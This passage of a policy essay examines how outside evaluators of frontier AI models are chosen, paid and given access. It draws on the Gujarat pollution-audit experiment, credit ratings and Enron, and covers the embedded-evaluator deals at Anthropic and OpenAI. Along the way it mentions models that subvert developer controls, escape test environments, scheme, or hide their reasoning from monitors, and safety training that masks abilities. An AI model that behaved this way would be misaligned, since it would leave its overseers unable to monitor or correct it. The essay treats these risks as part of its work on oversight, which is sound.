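A single evaluator has the lowest costs and, on DeAngelo's and Strausz's reasoning, the most to lose from dishonesty. If the law also required developers to use it, they could not punish an unfavorable report by going elsewhere. But the evaluator would have little reason to improve its methods or work quickly, and a budget cut could stop testing across the industry. Thurnherr and colleagues worry that government institutes could become such a "single point of failure", since public spending is falling in some countries.

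Competition should encourage evaluators to find better methods, provided their customers want them. A developer that expects to lose from a bad result may want a lenient evaluator instead. If five developers split three to two between two evaluators, then by the formula above, p would have to be at least a third to keep the larger evaluator honest and at least a half to keep the smaller one honest. The stricter evaluator would also risk losing clients to the other. Evaluators are less likely to compete on leniency if someone other than the developer assigns them.

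If every model goes to both evaluators, developers can't choose the more lenient one. If each evaluator catches 80% of dangers and their misses are independent, together they catch 96%. Two evaluators with similar training and tools would make some of the same mistakes, so the real figure would be lower. As the table shows, using both would cost $40 million, a third less than five in-house suites. Each evaluator would also know that the other might report what it concealed, which raises p for both.

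The work can also be split between developing an evaluation and conducting and interpreting it, a distinction drawn by Thurnherr and colleagues. Most of F goes on development. A government or charity could pay for tasks and software once and give them to several evaluators, who would run the tests and report separately. The UK's AI Security Institute already publishes a testing tool called Inspect. This would keep most of the saving without giving one organisation control of every verdict. Evaluators would still need some tasks of their own so that they don't share every blind spot. A small evaluator would also have as much reason as before to please a large client.

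### Who should develop which tests

Thurnherr and colleagues propose a way to decide who should develop evaluations. They compare government institutes, government institutes working with contractors, grant-funded independent organisations, and the AI companies themselves. Trager, who co-led the work, co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

The first step is to find out who could develop a given test, which requires knowledge of the risk, technical skill with the method, permission to see classified information, access to the model and enough money. The second step is to choose among them. Speed matters most when harm could come soon and no good test exists, while independence matters more as the possible harm to the public grows. If the best-qualified candidate has a conflict of interest, a public body should be able to check whether the test works.

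They apply this to three cases. A test of whether a model can give detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons may need classified data and extensive access to the model, so they assign it to government. They recommend funding several independent organisations to test whether a model helps people make such weapons with unclassified information, and perhaps requiring AI companies to develop tests that others can verify. They recommend the same for tests of hacking ability that treat the model as a closed box, because cybersecurity expertise is common outside government.

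The recommendations follow the costs fairly closely. Government is best placed to run tests whose main expense is something it already has, such as cleared staff. Where expertise is widely available and F is low, relying on a single developer of tests offers less advantage, and having several approaches offers more. The break-ins of 2026 complicate the third case. A hacking test now needs an environment that a very capable model cannot escape, and few independent organisations have shown they can build and monitor one. A shared, carefully inspected facility for cyber tests may therefore be worth its cost even if many organisations write the tasks.

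### The evaluators' size and budgets

METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024 and spent $8.2 million, about half of it on pay, according to the tax filing summarised in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in the previous six months. CNBC reported this figure alongside the 2024 contributions, but donors may pay a commitment over several years, so METR's annual income has not necessarily risen fivefold. METR says the money comes from foundations, individuals and government bodies.

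Hiring may now be a tighter limit than money. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that Beth Barnes told Business Insider METR was struggling to find enough researchers despite its funds. At the time, METR had about 35 employees and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000, more than twice what the highest-paid employee in its 2024 filing had earned. At $500,000 a year, the two years of work behind v in the example would cost $1 million instead of $0.5 million.

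METR still had fewer than 50 full-time staff in October 2026, CNBC reported. Sending six researchers to each of the five leading developers, as it has to Anthropic, would require 30. In November its website listed 27 technical staff besides its leaders, and they also have to write new tasks, investigate incidents and test models without an invitation from the developer. OpenAI has divided its first round of embedded assessments among METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models.

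Government testers vary widely in their resources. Britain gave the task force that became the AI Security Institute an initial £100 million in 2023, while the US Congress allowed up to $10 million for the American institute in its 2024 budget. Founders Pledge argues that the EU's AI Office has the power to enforce safety standards on manipulation and similar risks but lacks the capacity, so it relies on non-profits that need short-term funding.

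Private evaluators can grow quickly when investors expect a return. Vals AI, a company that measures how well models do professional work, went from eight employees to roughly 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. Its customers want to know which model is most useful to them. A test of whether a model could help start a pandemic has far fewer buyers, and the developers who might pay for one also have the most to lose from a bad result.

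## Who chooses and pays the evaluator

A developer that hires its own evaluator can pick a lenient one and drop any that reports a danger. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in which the researchers and the state's pollution regulator changed who chose, paid and checked the factories' auditors.

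### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat had required its more polluting plants to submit an annual environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm, which visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the regulator. The rules looked strict on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certification.

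Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. Plants in the comparison group paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of plant in the sample, would have cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors therefore cannot have taken all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers picked half of the plants at random and randomly assigned each one an auditor, which it had to accept. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges then made unannounced "backchecks" on a random 20% of the auditors' readings, measuring the same pollutants in the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy.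 The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of the other plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, while backchecks found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. Many of these false readings were just under the limit, where they would attract little attention.

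The new system cut these false passes by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them. The improvement therefore came at least partly from the incentives, not only from more honest firms joining the scheme.

Six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants in the new system. Most of the fall was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could have been due to chance. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator's penalties. Plants slightly over a limit rarely faced closure or had their power cut off, but the regulator imposed or threatened these penalties in over 70% of cases where a plant was more than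 ten times over. In the earlier illustration's terms, better audits raised q for every plant, but only the dirtiest faced a K large enough to make cleaning up worthwhile.

The researchers made all the changes at once, so they could not say how much each one contributed. They expected the changes to depend on one another. An auditor that nobody checked could take the higher fee and still report whatever the plant wanted. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would win business despite the backchecks. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped too, although it had no separate comparison group.

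Two years is also a short time, and Duflo and colleagues warn that backcheckers might eventually collude with auditors. The regulator was convinced enough to require random assignment from 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. 3ie (2019) reported that the regulator also adopted a predetermined fee.

### What carries over to AI

Many of the rules now proposed for AI evaluators, including certification, rotation and penalties for false reports, resemble Gujarat's old rules for auditors. Gujarat's rules did not stop false reporting while the plants chose and paid their auditors. This is a good reason to doubt that a code of conduct alone will keep AI evaluators honest if developers hire them.

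The backchecks would be harder to copy for AI evaluations. Pollution has a standard method of measurement, so large gaps between readings taken days apart at many plants are suspicious. If two evaluators disagree about whether a model can help with a cyberattack, one may have been better at drawing out the model's abilities. Paying evaluators for accuracy would require cases with a known answer, such as test models with planted weaknesses.

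Repeat testing could still expose careless work, and it need not cost much. In the earlier example of a shared evaluator testing 20 models, repeating a random 20% of the tests would add $2 million to the $20 million bill. A dishonest evaluator that tested four models would have a 59% chance of having at least one of its tests repeated.

Random assignment is also harder in a small field. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, whereas AI has a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide, and most specialise. But even a coin toss between two qualified evaluators would stop a developer from choosing the more lenient one. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor must spend heavily to learn a client's business, and these would suit AI.

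The biggest difference is legal. A plant in Gujarat could lose its power supply if it filed no audit, yet roughly 30% of the plants in the sample filed none in a given year, some because they claimed to be exempt. A frontier developer that was assigned a strict evaluator could usually decline the test. Random assignment would therefore work best where a law or a binding contract requires the test.

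### Credit ratings and Enron

A company that issues a bond usually pays the agency that rates it, and wants a high rating. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) models a market in which agencies can exaggerate a bond's quality, issuers buy only the ratings they like, and some investors take ratings at face value. An agency weighs the fee for a good rating against the damage to its reputation if the bond fails. It is more likely to exaggerate in a boom, when more investors are trusting and failures are less likely. Competition can make things worse because it gives issuers more agencies to choose from.

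Shopping for a favorable evaluator does harm even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose a developer hires three evaluators, each of which independently catches 80% of dangerous models, and publishes only a clean report if it gets one. A dangerous model would get at least one clean report 49% of the time, compared with 20% for a single evaluator. If the developer had to publish all three reports, the chance that a dangerous model passed all three would be under 1%.

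Two studies summarised by Duflo and colleagues provide evidence that fees influence credit ratings. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams at the same agency that rated CDOs, which are investments built from bundles of debt. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued them, and the gap between their ratings predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that issuers paid and one that investors paid. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. These findings suggest that agencies face pressure, but they are weaker evidence that issuers shop for favourable ratings, because researchers usually can't see the ratings that issuers discard.

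In 2008, New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, persuaded the credit rating agencies to agree to charge issuers upfront. If an agency's fee no longer depends on the rating it gives, it has less reason to inflate that rating, but it may still want to be hired to rate the issuer's next bond.

Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, also earned millions of dollars in consulting fees from the company. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) argue in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it didn't want to upset a valuable client. An auditor that also works as a client's consultant risks losing both its audit and consulting fees when it reports bad news.

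After Enron's collapse, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 restricted the other services that auditors could sell to the companies they audited. It also put auditors under a non-profit body that decides who may audit public companies and can investigate and fine auditors. Three former heads of the SEC, the US financial regulator, wanted a rule making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt one. Companies still choose and pay their auditors.

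### How AI evaluators are paid

The same problem remains unsettled in AI. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) noted that leading developers had agreed to bring in outside evaluators before anyone had worked out how to fund them.

METR, which takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, assessed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic still decides whether to invite METR back. METR has acknowledged that the access it gets from AI companies "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship" with them, NPR reported. METR has some protection from this pressure because it can test released models without an invitation.

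Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture is closer to the old system in Gujarat. Anthropic chose Accenture and pays it directly for the work. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, is in charge of the evaluation. Over five years, Anthropic and Accenture each plan to spend $1 billion or more on AI safety. They have also run a joint business group since December 2025, and NPR describes their other work together as promoting businesses' use of Anthropic's AI tools. Neither company mentioned the possible conflict of interest in its press release about the evaluation.

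Accenture's position resembles Andersen's at Enron, since an unwelcome finding could put its other business with Anthropic at risk. Accenture might also lose some of its many other clients if it concealed a danger, but Andersen faced the same risk. It would help if Faculty's staff had no stake in the joint business and Anthropic could not end the contract early because of a finding. The evaluation could still be excellent, but an outsider would have trouble telling whether a reassuring report reflected Anthropic's safety or Accenture's wish to keep its business.

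Anthropic is also discussing trials with non-profits that would cover their own costs. This is better for independence, but it would leave donors paying for tests at a company worth almost $1 trillion. Koivula and Tlaie wrote in July 2025 that philanthropic money had helped fill the gap but was unpredictable and insufficient. METR's $71 million in new commitments makes that less true of METR but does little for smaller evaluators.

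Taxpayers fund government evaluators such as UK AISI, so a developer cannot cut an evaluator's budget in response to a bad report. It can still refuse to let the evaluator test an unreleased model. A government may also want the AI industry to grow, and the histories of the Atomic Energy Commission and the Minerals Management Service show how such aims can affect safety work. Brundage and colleagues therefore say that auditors should be free from political as well as commercial influence.

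### A pooled fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate this would be between $10 million and $50 million for a leading company, and even the lower figure is more than METR spent in 2024. Philanthropists could also contribute. The Frontier Model Forum would bring together the first contributors, and an independent non-profit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society.

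The fund would set minimum qualifications for assessors and rotate those working with a single company after a fixed period. Assessors could use a protected channel to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions. The proposal was inspired by TÜV, the German inspection organisations. After a boiler explosion at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 business owners founded the association that became the first TÜV, to inspect and insure steam boilers. Because it insured the boilers, the association had its own reason to find faults, which an AI fund would lack unless it shared the cost of accidents.

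A fund would stop a developer from punishing an evaluator by withholding its fee. It would work like the central pool in Gujarat, and could also copy the random assignment used there. If contributions were voluntary, though, a developer that disliked the fund's assessors could stop paying, and the fund's managers might avoid the strictest assessors for fear of losing a contributor. A levy set by law would prevent this. The formula would also need adjusting for developers that rent most of their computers and so have little capital spending of their own.

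The arrangements differ in who chooses the evaluator, who pays, and what the evaluator could lose:

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | What the evaluator may lose by reporting a danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | Future audits |
| Gujarat, experiment | Researchers, by lot | A central pool | Little |
| METR | The developer, by invitation | Foundations, individuals and government bodies | Access to unreleased models |
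| Accenture's Faculty at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | The contract, and perhaps other business |
| Government institute | The developer, by invitation | Taxpayers | Access and political support |
| Proposed pooled fund | The fund | Developers jointly | Contributions to the fund, if voluntary |

Moving down a row does not always improve matters. A developer can deny METR access on its own, but to hurt an assessor paid by an industry-wide fund, it would have to withdraw from the fund. Some proposals for licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs) would let the developer choose among them, and this kind of choice did much of the damage in Gujarat.

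### The rules evaluators have written

The AI Evaluator Forum, the evaluators' industry group, has written a voluntary standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions for an evaluation to count as independent. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes its main requirements. The developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest. A checklist covers, for example, whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. The evaluator must also disclose any share that a competitor owns in it.

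In a disclosure under the AEF-1 standard, SecureBio reported that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days to test the company's Astra model before release, but that it got four. The standard says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20, according to NPR. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit the time it had. Disclosure under the standard let readers see that the test was rushed, but did not get SecureBio more time.

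The AI Evaluator Forum went further in September 2026 with *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter that more than 100 people signed. It says that developers should not own or govern embedded evaluators, have other significant commercial business with them, or give them any reward that depends on what they find. The letter also says that developers should bring in several evaluators with different expertise and let them explain where they disagree. It calls for protection against retaliation, including funding that would continue after an unflattering result. Its other conditions concern access and publication.

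Accenture's work for Anthropic breaks the letter's rule on commercial business if the two companies' joint business group counts as significant. The rule is sensible in light of Enron. But some signatories lead organisations, including Transluce and FAR.AI, that could compete with Accenture for such work, so they also have an interest in the rule.

Brundage and colleagues proposed stricter rules in January 2026. The rules would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships with developers, and would standardise the terms of an audit so that companies could not shop for a favourable one. People moving between auditors and the industry would face a cooling-off period. A non-profit modelled on the American body that oversees accountants would audit the auditors and could revoke their accreditation.

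Neither document forbids a developer from choosing and paying its own evaluator, though Brundage and colleagues say other ways of paying need urgent exploration. Until someone finds an alternative, their proposals would give AI something like the American accounting system after Enron. That would be an improvement, but Duflo and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of payer and random checks deserve at least as much attention as disclosure rules.

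### Job offers, donors and the next invitation

Bak-Coleman thinks the forum's members are much less independent than they appear. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), he traced how staff move between AI companies, charities and evaluators. People involved in the forum responded by pointing him to AEF-1, and he listed its loopholes in his second post.

The checklist asks only about current employment. According to Bak-Coleman, an evaluator on METR's assessment of Anthropic's AI research was discussing a job with Anthropic at the time, yet the checklist correctly recorded that nobody on the evaluation worked for the company. Another METR evaluator helped assess OpenAI after leaving it, and the checklist did not mention this either. Scientific journals often ask about earlier ties. PNAS, for example, requires authors to disclose competing interests from the previous 48 months.

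METR discloses more than the checklist asks for. Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is METR's own list of disclosures for that assessment. METR has also disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff and that some of its evaluators have close personal relationships with people at the companies. It recently adopted a conflict-of-interest policy under which it weighs possible bias against the skills an assessment requires.

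Evaluators can reasonably answer that experts with no ties to the industry are scarce. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the safety consultancy Adelard and has worked on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that people with the right expertise have probably crossed paths during their careers. This is a good argument against banning everyone who has worked for a developer. It doesn't justify leaving job talks or recent employment off a checklist, since disclosing them takes almost no effort. Someone negotiating for a job at a developer could also refrain from assessing that developer until the talks end.

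A conflict can also involve a competitor. In April 2025 Anthropic invested in Goodfire, one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. If Anthropic still owns the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not rule out the assessment. Bak-Coleman found no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire. An evaluator in this position might be too harsh on its investor's rival, or pass what it learns to the investor. American heart associations handle a similar problem by letting experts with ties to a competing product discuss a recommendation but not vote on it. Similarly, an evaluator could have people without such ties approve its conclusions.

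Bak-Coleman's larger objection is that billionaires who have invested in AI companies also fund charities that fund evaluators. He compares this to oil investors funding a charity that pays for environmental inspections, and asks whether the public would trust the inspectors. Under METR's own policy, staff should ask whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details of a conflict would trust the assessment materially less, and Bak-Coleman thinks many outsiders would.

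He expects the reply that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles, and that former employees of AI companies have sold theirs. Such steps reduce the personal gain, but a charity that still owns the shares could have less to give away if the share price fell. METR refuses money from AI companies and their employees, but this policy would not necessarily exclude an investor in those companies.

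It is harder to say which way the donors' interests would bias a result. An investor in a developer might prefer a reassuring report, while a donor worried about human extinction might prefer an alarming one, and the same person could be both. Bak-Coleman shows that the connections exist, but not that they have changed a finding. People without these ties could look for such an effect by reassessing the evaluators' evidence and checking whether the evaluators are more lenient towards companies in which their donors hold shares. If the evaluators are equally strict with all companies, the donors' stakes would matter mainly for public trust. In the meantime, evaluators could publish their large donors' holdings in AI companies, which Bak-Coleman says AEF-1 does not require.

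An evaluator's hope of future access to a developer's models is the hardest conflict of interest to remove, because it affects even evaluators with no shares, fees or job offers from the developer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that developers have "all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. Disclosure would tell readers about the conflict but would not remove it.

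The forum's letter is meant to protect evaluators from retaliation through lawsuits and lost funding, but they also need protection against losing access. A developer could guarantee an evaluator by contract the same access to its next several models whatever the evaluator finds, with a third party to decide whether the evaluator has broken the terms. The evaluator would then be closer to the position of Gujarat's assigned auditors, whom the plants could not dismiss for a reading they disliked.

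## What evaluators may see and what they may publish

A guarantee of continued access helps an evaluator only if the access is deep enough to reveal a danger. A developer can offer outsiders the product its customers use, a version without safeguards, the model's training records, or the chance to work alongside the people who built the model. The level of access affects q, the chance in the earlier illustration that a test catches a dangerous model. Anthropic and OpenAI also keep some say over what evaluators publish.

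### How missing access distorts a result

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, an evaluator can send prompts and read the answers. With grey-box access, the evaluator can also see some of the model's internal calculations and fine-tune it on their own examples. With white-box access, the evaluator can see all of those calculations and change them.

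An evaluator who can use only the public product has to test the model with its safeguards on. If the model refuses to explain how to grow a virus, the evaluator cannot tell whether it is unable to or the safeguards prevented it. Limits on the number of prompts can also cause evaluators to miss rare successes. Suppose a model would complete a dangerous task once in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator with 200 attempts has an 18% chance of seeing it succeed, and one with 3,000 attempts has a 95% chance. Customers making millions of attempts between them would almost certainly see it.

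A developer can help evaluators by giving them a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not learned to refuse harmful requests, and by switching off the filters that block dangerous prompts and answers. AI Lab Watch argued in 2024 that evaluators should get somewhat deeper access than users, because their failure to find a danger is then better evidence that users will fail too. Evaluators need much deeper access to judge what a thief could do with stolen weights, since the thief could retrain the model at will. Testing only the unprotected version may raise a false alarm about a well-guarded product, so it helps to test the protected version too.

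Safety training can hide an ability without removing it, and fine-tuning may bring it back. This was one reason ARC's tests of GPT-4 were inconclusive. The risk of a false negative is greatest when customers or thieves can later retrain the model.

Grey-box access can make a score more precise by letting evaluators read the probability a language model assigns to each word or part of a word that could come next. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a multiple-choice question about viruses 30% of the time. In ten attempts, it has about a 15% chance of getting five or more right, which could cause a false alarm, and about the same chance of getting one or none right, which could cause a false negative. An evaluator with grey-box access can read the 30% directly. With white-box access, evaluators can also search inside the model for signs of deception. Charnock and colleagues cite research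 that used this kind of access to uncover dangerous abilities that prompting had missed.

Evaluators may need to see a model's training data to interpret its success on a test. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, give the example of GPT-4 drawing a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making diagrams. The drawing looked impressive, but people had posted many TikZ animals online, and GPT-4 may have trained on them. A model that completes a hacking task may likewise be repeating a solution from its training data. An evaluator with access to the data could check for this and see which dangerous subjects it covered most.

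Some dangers never appear in a test of the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo wants to check four claims about a model, set out in its *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026): that training did not reward the model for subverting its developer's controls, that strong tests found no tendency to subvert them, that the model never tried to during internal use, and that monitors would notice reasoning that led to subversion. Prompting the finished model mainly provides evidence about the second claim. Checking the first requires training records, and checking the third requires logs of how the company's own staff used the model.

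Time also limits what evaluators can do. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new methods or rerun failed tests. But during a longer test, the developer may keep changing the model, so the evaluator may end up describing an old version.

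### How access grew

At first, developers made little use of outside evaluators before releasing models. AI Lab Watch found in 2024 that METR seemed to have had no access to unreleased models since testing GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023, though many people in AI safety believed its access was continuing. The only developer it could find that had recently shared models before release was Google DeepMind, which gave outside groups, apparently including UK AISI, access to Gemini models. Google left the models' safety training in place and did not allow fine-tuning. Anthropic had said that working with METR required "significant science and engineering support" from its staff, but AI Lab Watch could not see why it would be hard to let outsiders query a version without filters.

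Access improved over the next two years. METR lists no reports between March 2023 and August 2024, but 11 in partnership with developers since then. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of autonomy, scheming, laboratory planning and hacking. Anthropic gave METR unredacted internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees for a 2025 review of its pilot risk report. For the Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR read the chains of thought of internal models at four developers. The developers could keep their non-public evidence out of the published version but had no editorial control.

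In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to OpenAI for three weeks to examine how it monitored its own agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They had to work on OpenAI devices that stayed on the premises, and someone accompanied them on site. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact. The evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions, so readers had no way to know how much was missing.

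### What an evaluator stands to lose

A developer that can withdraw this kind of access can influence an evaluator, even one it does not pay. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", according to The Indian Express.

METR and Redwood said the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced their judgement in drafting, editing and redacting their report on the Hugging Face break-in. They changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, and OpenAI redacted non-public information. METR and Redwood stood by their findings and said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

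The investigation also shows how much access can depend on persistence. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit, but it grew to six days over three visits. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. Even then, they had so much to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described in their report as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers" (quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026).

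Evaluators sometimes publish harsh verdicts on developers they depend on. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and concluded that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. One of METR's objections was that Anthropic's survey of how its staff used the model provided little evidence about the overall risk. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR deeper access than it gave any other evaluator.

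So evaluators don't always lose access when they publish criticism. But we can't infer from one published criticism how many others evaluators softened or left out. Someone both sides trusted could compare the evaluators' private reports with the published ones and count the criticisms left out. If there were few, apart from those that would reveal real secrets, the worry about leverage would be much weaker.

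### The pledges and the dispute over editorial control

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in independent evaluators with employee-level access. Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei also said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence".

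The companies were less generous in private negotiations, according to the Reuters report in The Indian Express. Two people familiar with the talks said that as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. One of these people said Anthropic's position appeared to have softened by 8 October. Reuters also saw a contract that could stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

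Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports, but that it would redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. These terms improved on those it had given METR and Redwood that summer.

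Under either company's rules, an evaluator could still reach an honest conclusion but be unable to support it in public. Suppose it finds that a monitor misses a fifth of harmful actions, and the developer removes that number and the examples from the report. The published statement that "monitoring has gaps" would be true, but readers could not tell whether the gaps were serious.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

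Evaluators inside a company also need employees willing to talk to them. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* reports that OpenAI told AFP they had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. The alleged violations included work involving an outside organisation that evaluates AI models.

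Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had told him verbally that it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR. He said the company gave no details and that "talking to METR was my job". He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents were thinking. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. According to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the three fired researchers wrote in a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing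 material.

OpenAI answered the letter on 9 October. Its statement, in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, referred to a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". OpenAI denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. It also said it forgives good-faith mistakes and remains committed to embedding outside assessors. It gave no details of the breach because it generally keeps employment matters private.

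These statements don't establish who is right. OpenAI may have evidence of a serious leak that it cannot fairly publish. Korbak's own writing is some evidence that the company tolerated criticism, since he said in September that he was happy to be allowed to say how unhappy he was with it. But the remaining employees have now heard that a colleague lost his job over how he spoke to an evaluator, and OpenAI has not said publicly what he did wrong. Some will probably say less as a result. Written rules on what staff may tell evaluators would help, as would a neutral reviewer who could examine the evidence and publish only whether it supports the charge.

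### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic announced its terms for METR on 15 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees can use roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or details of the model's architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues working on alignment.

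Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR may challenge them publicly without revealing what they cover. Anthropic compared the arrangement to stationing bank regulators permanently inside the largest banks, but unlike those banks, Anthropic can remove its evaluators.

Excluding architecture could hide an important change from evaluators. If a developer built a model that did more of its reasoning internally and wrote less of it down, monitors that read the written reasoning would catch less. The change would be both a trade secret and a reason for concern. METR might infer it from the model's behaviour, but asking the developer would be easier.

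METR has the highest of three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. SecureBio, at the lowest level, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said that after this review it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish.

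A developer has good reason to be careful with an evaluator it does not know well. But an evaluator that hopes for promotion has a reason to be agreeable, because Anthropic decides who moves up. Anthropic could reduce this pressure by publishing the criteria for promotion in advance and limiting them to security and competence. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic requires evaluators to be independent, for example by not holding its shares or receiving its funding.

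### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The shared protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover the scope of each assessment, secure on-site work, disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication.

Apollo has the longest announced assignment. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside OpenAI checking the company's four claims about subversion. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI will provide relevant code, data and training results, and will let Apollo query intermediate versions of models. OpenAI can withhold information that is technically infeasible to provide, creates a security risk or would reveal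 intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable.

OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest others. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. If 5 of 100 employees knew about a problem and OpenAI picked 10 at random for interviews, there would be a 42% chance that at least one of the 10 knew. A manager who wanted to hide the problem could reduce that chance to zero by approving only employees who didn't know about it.

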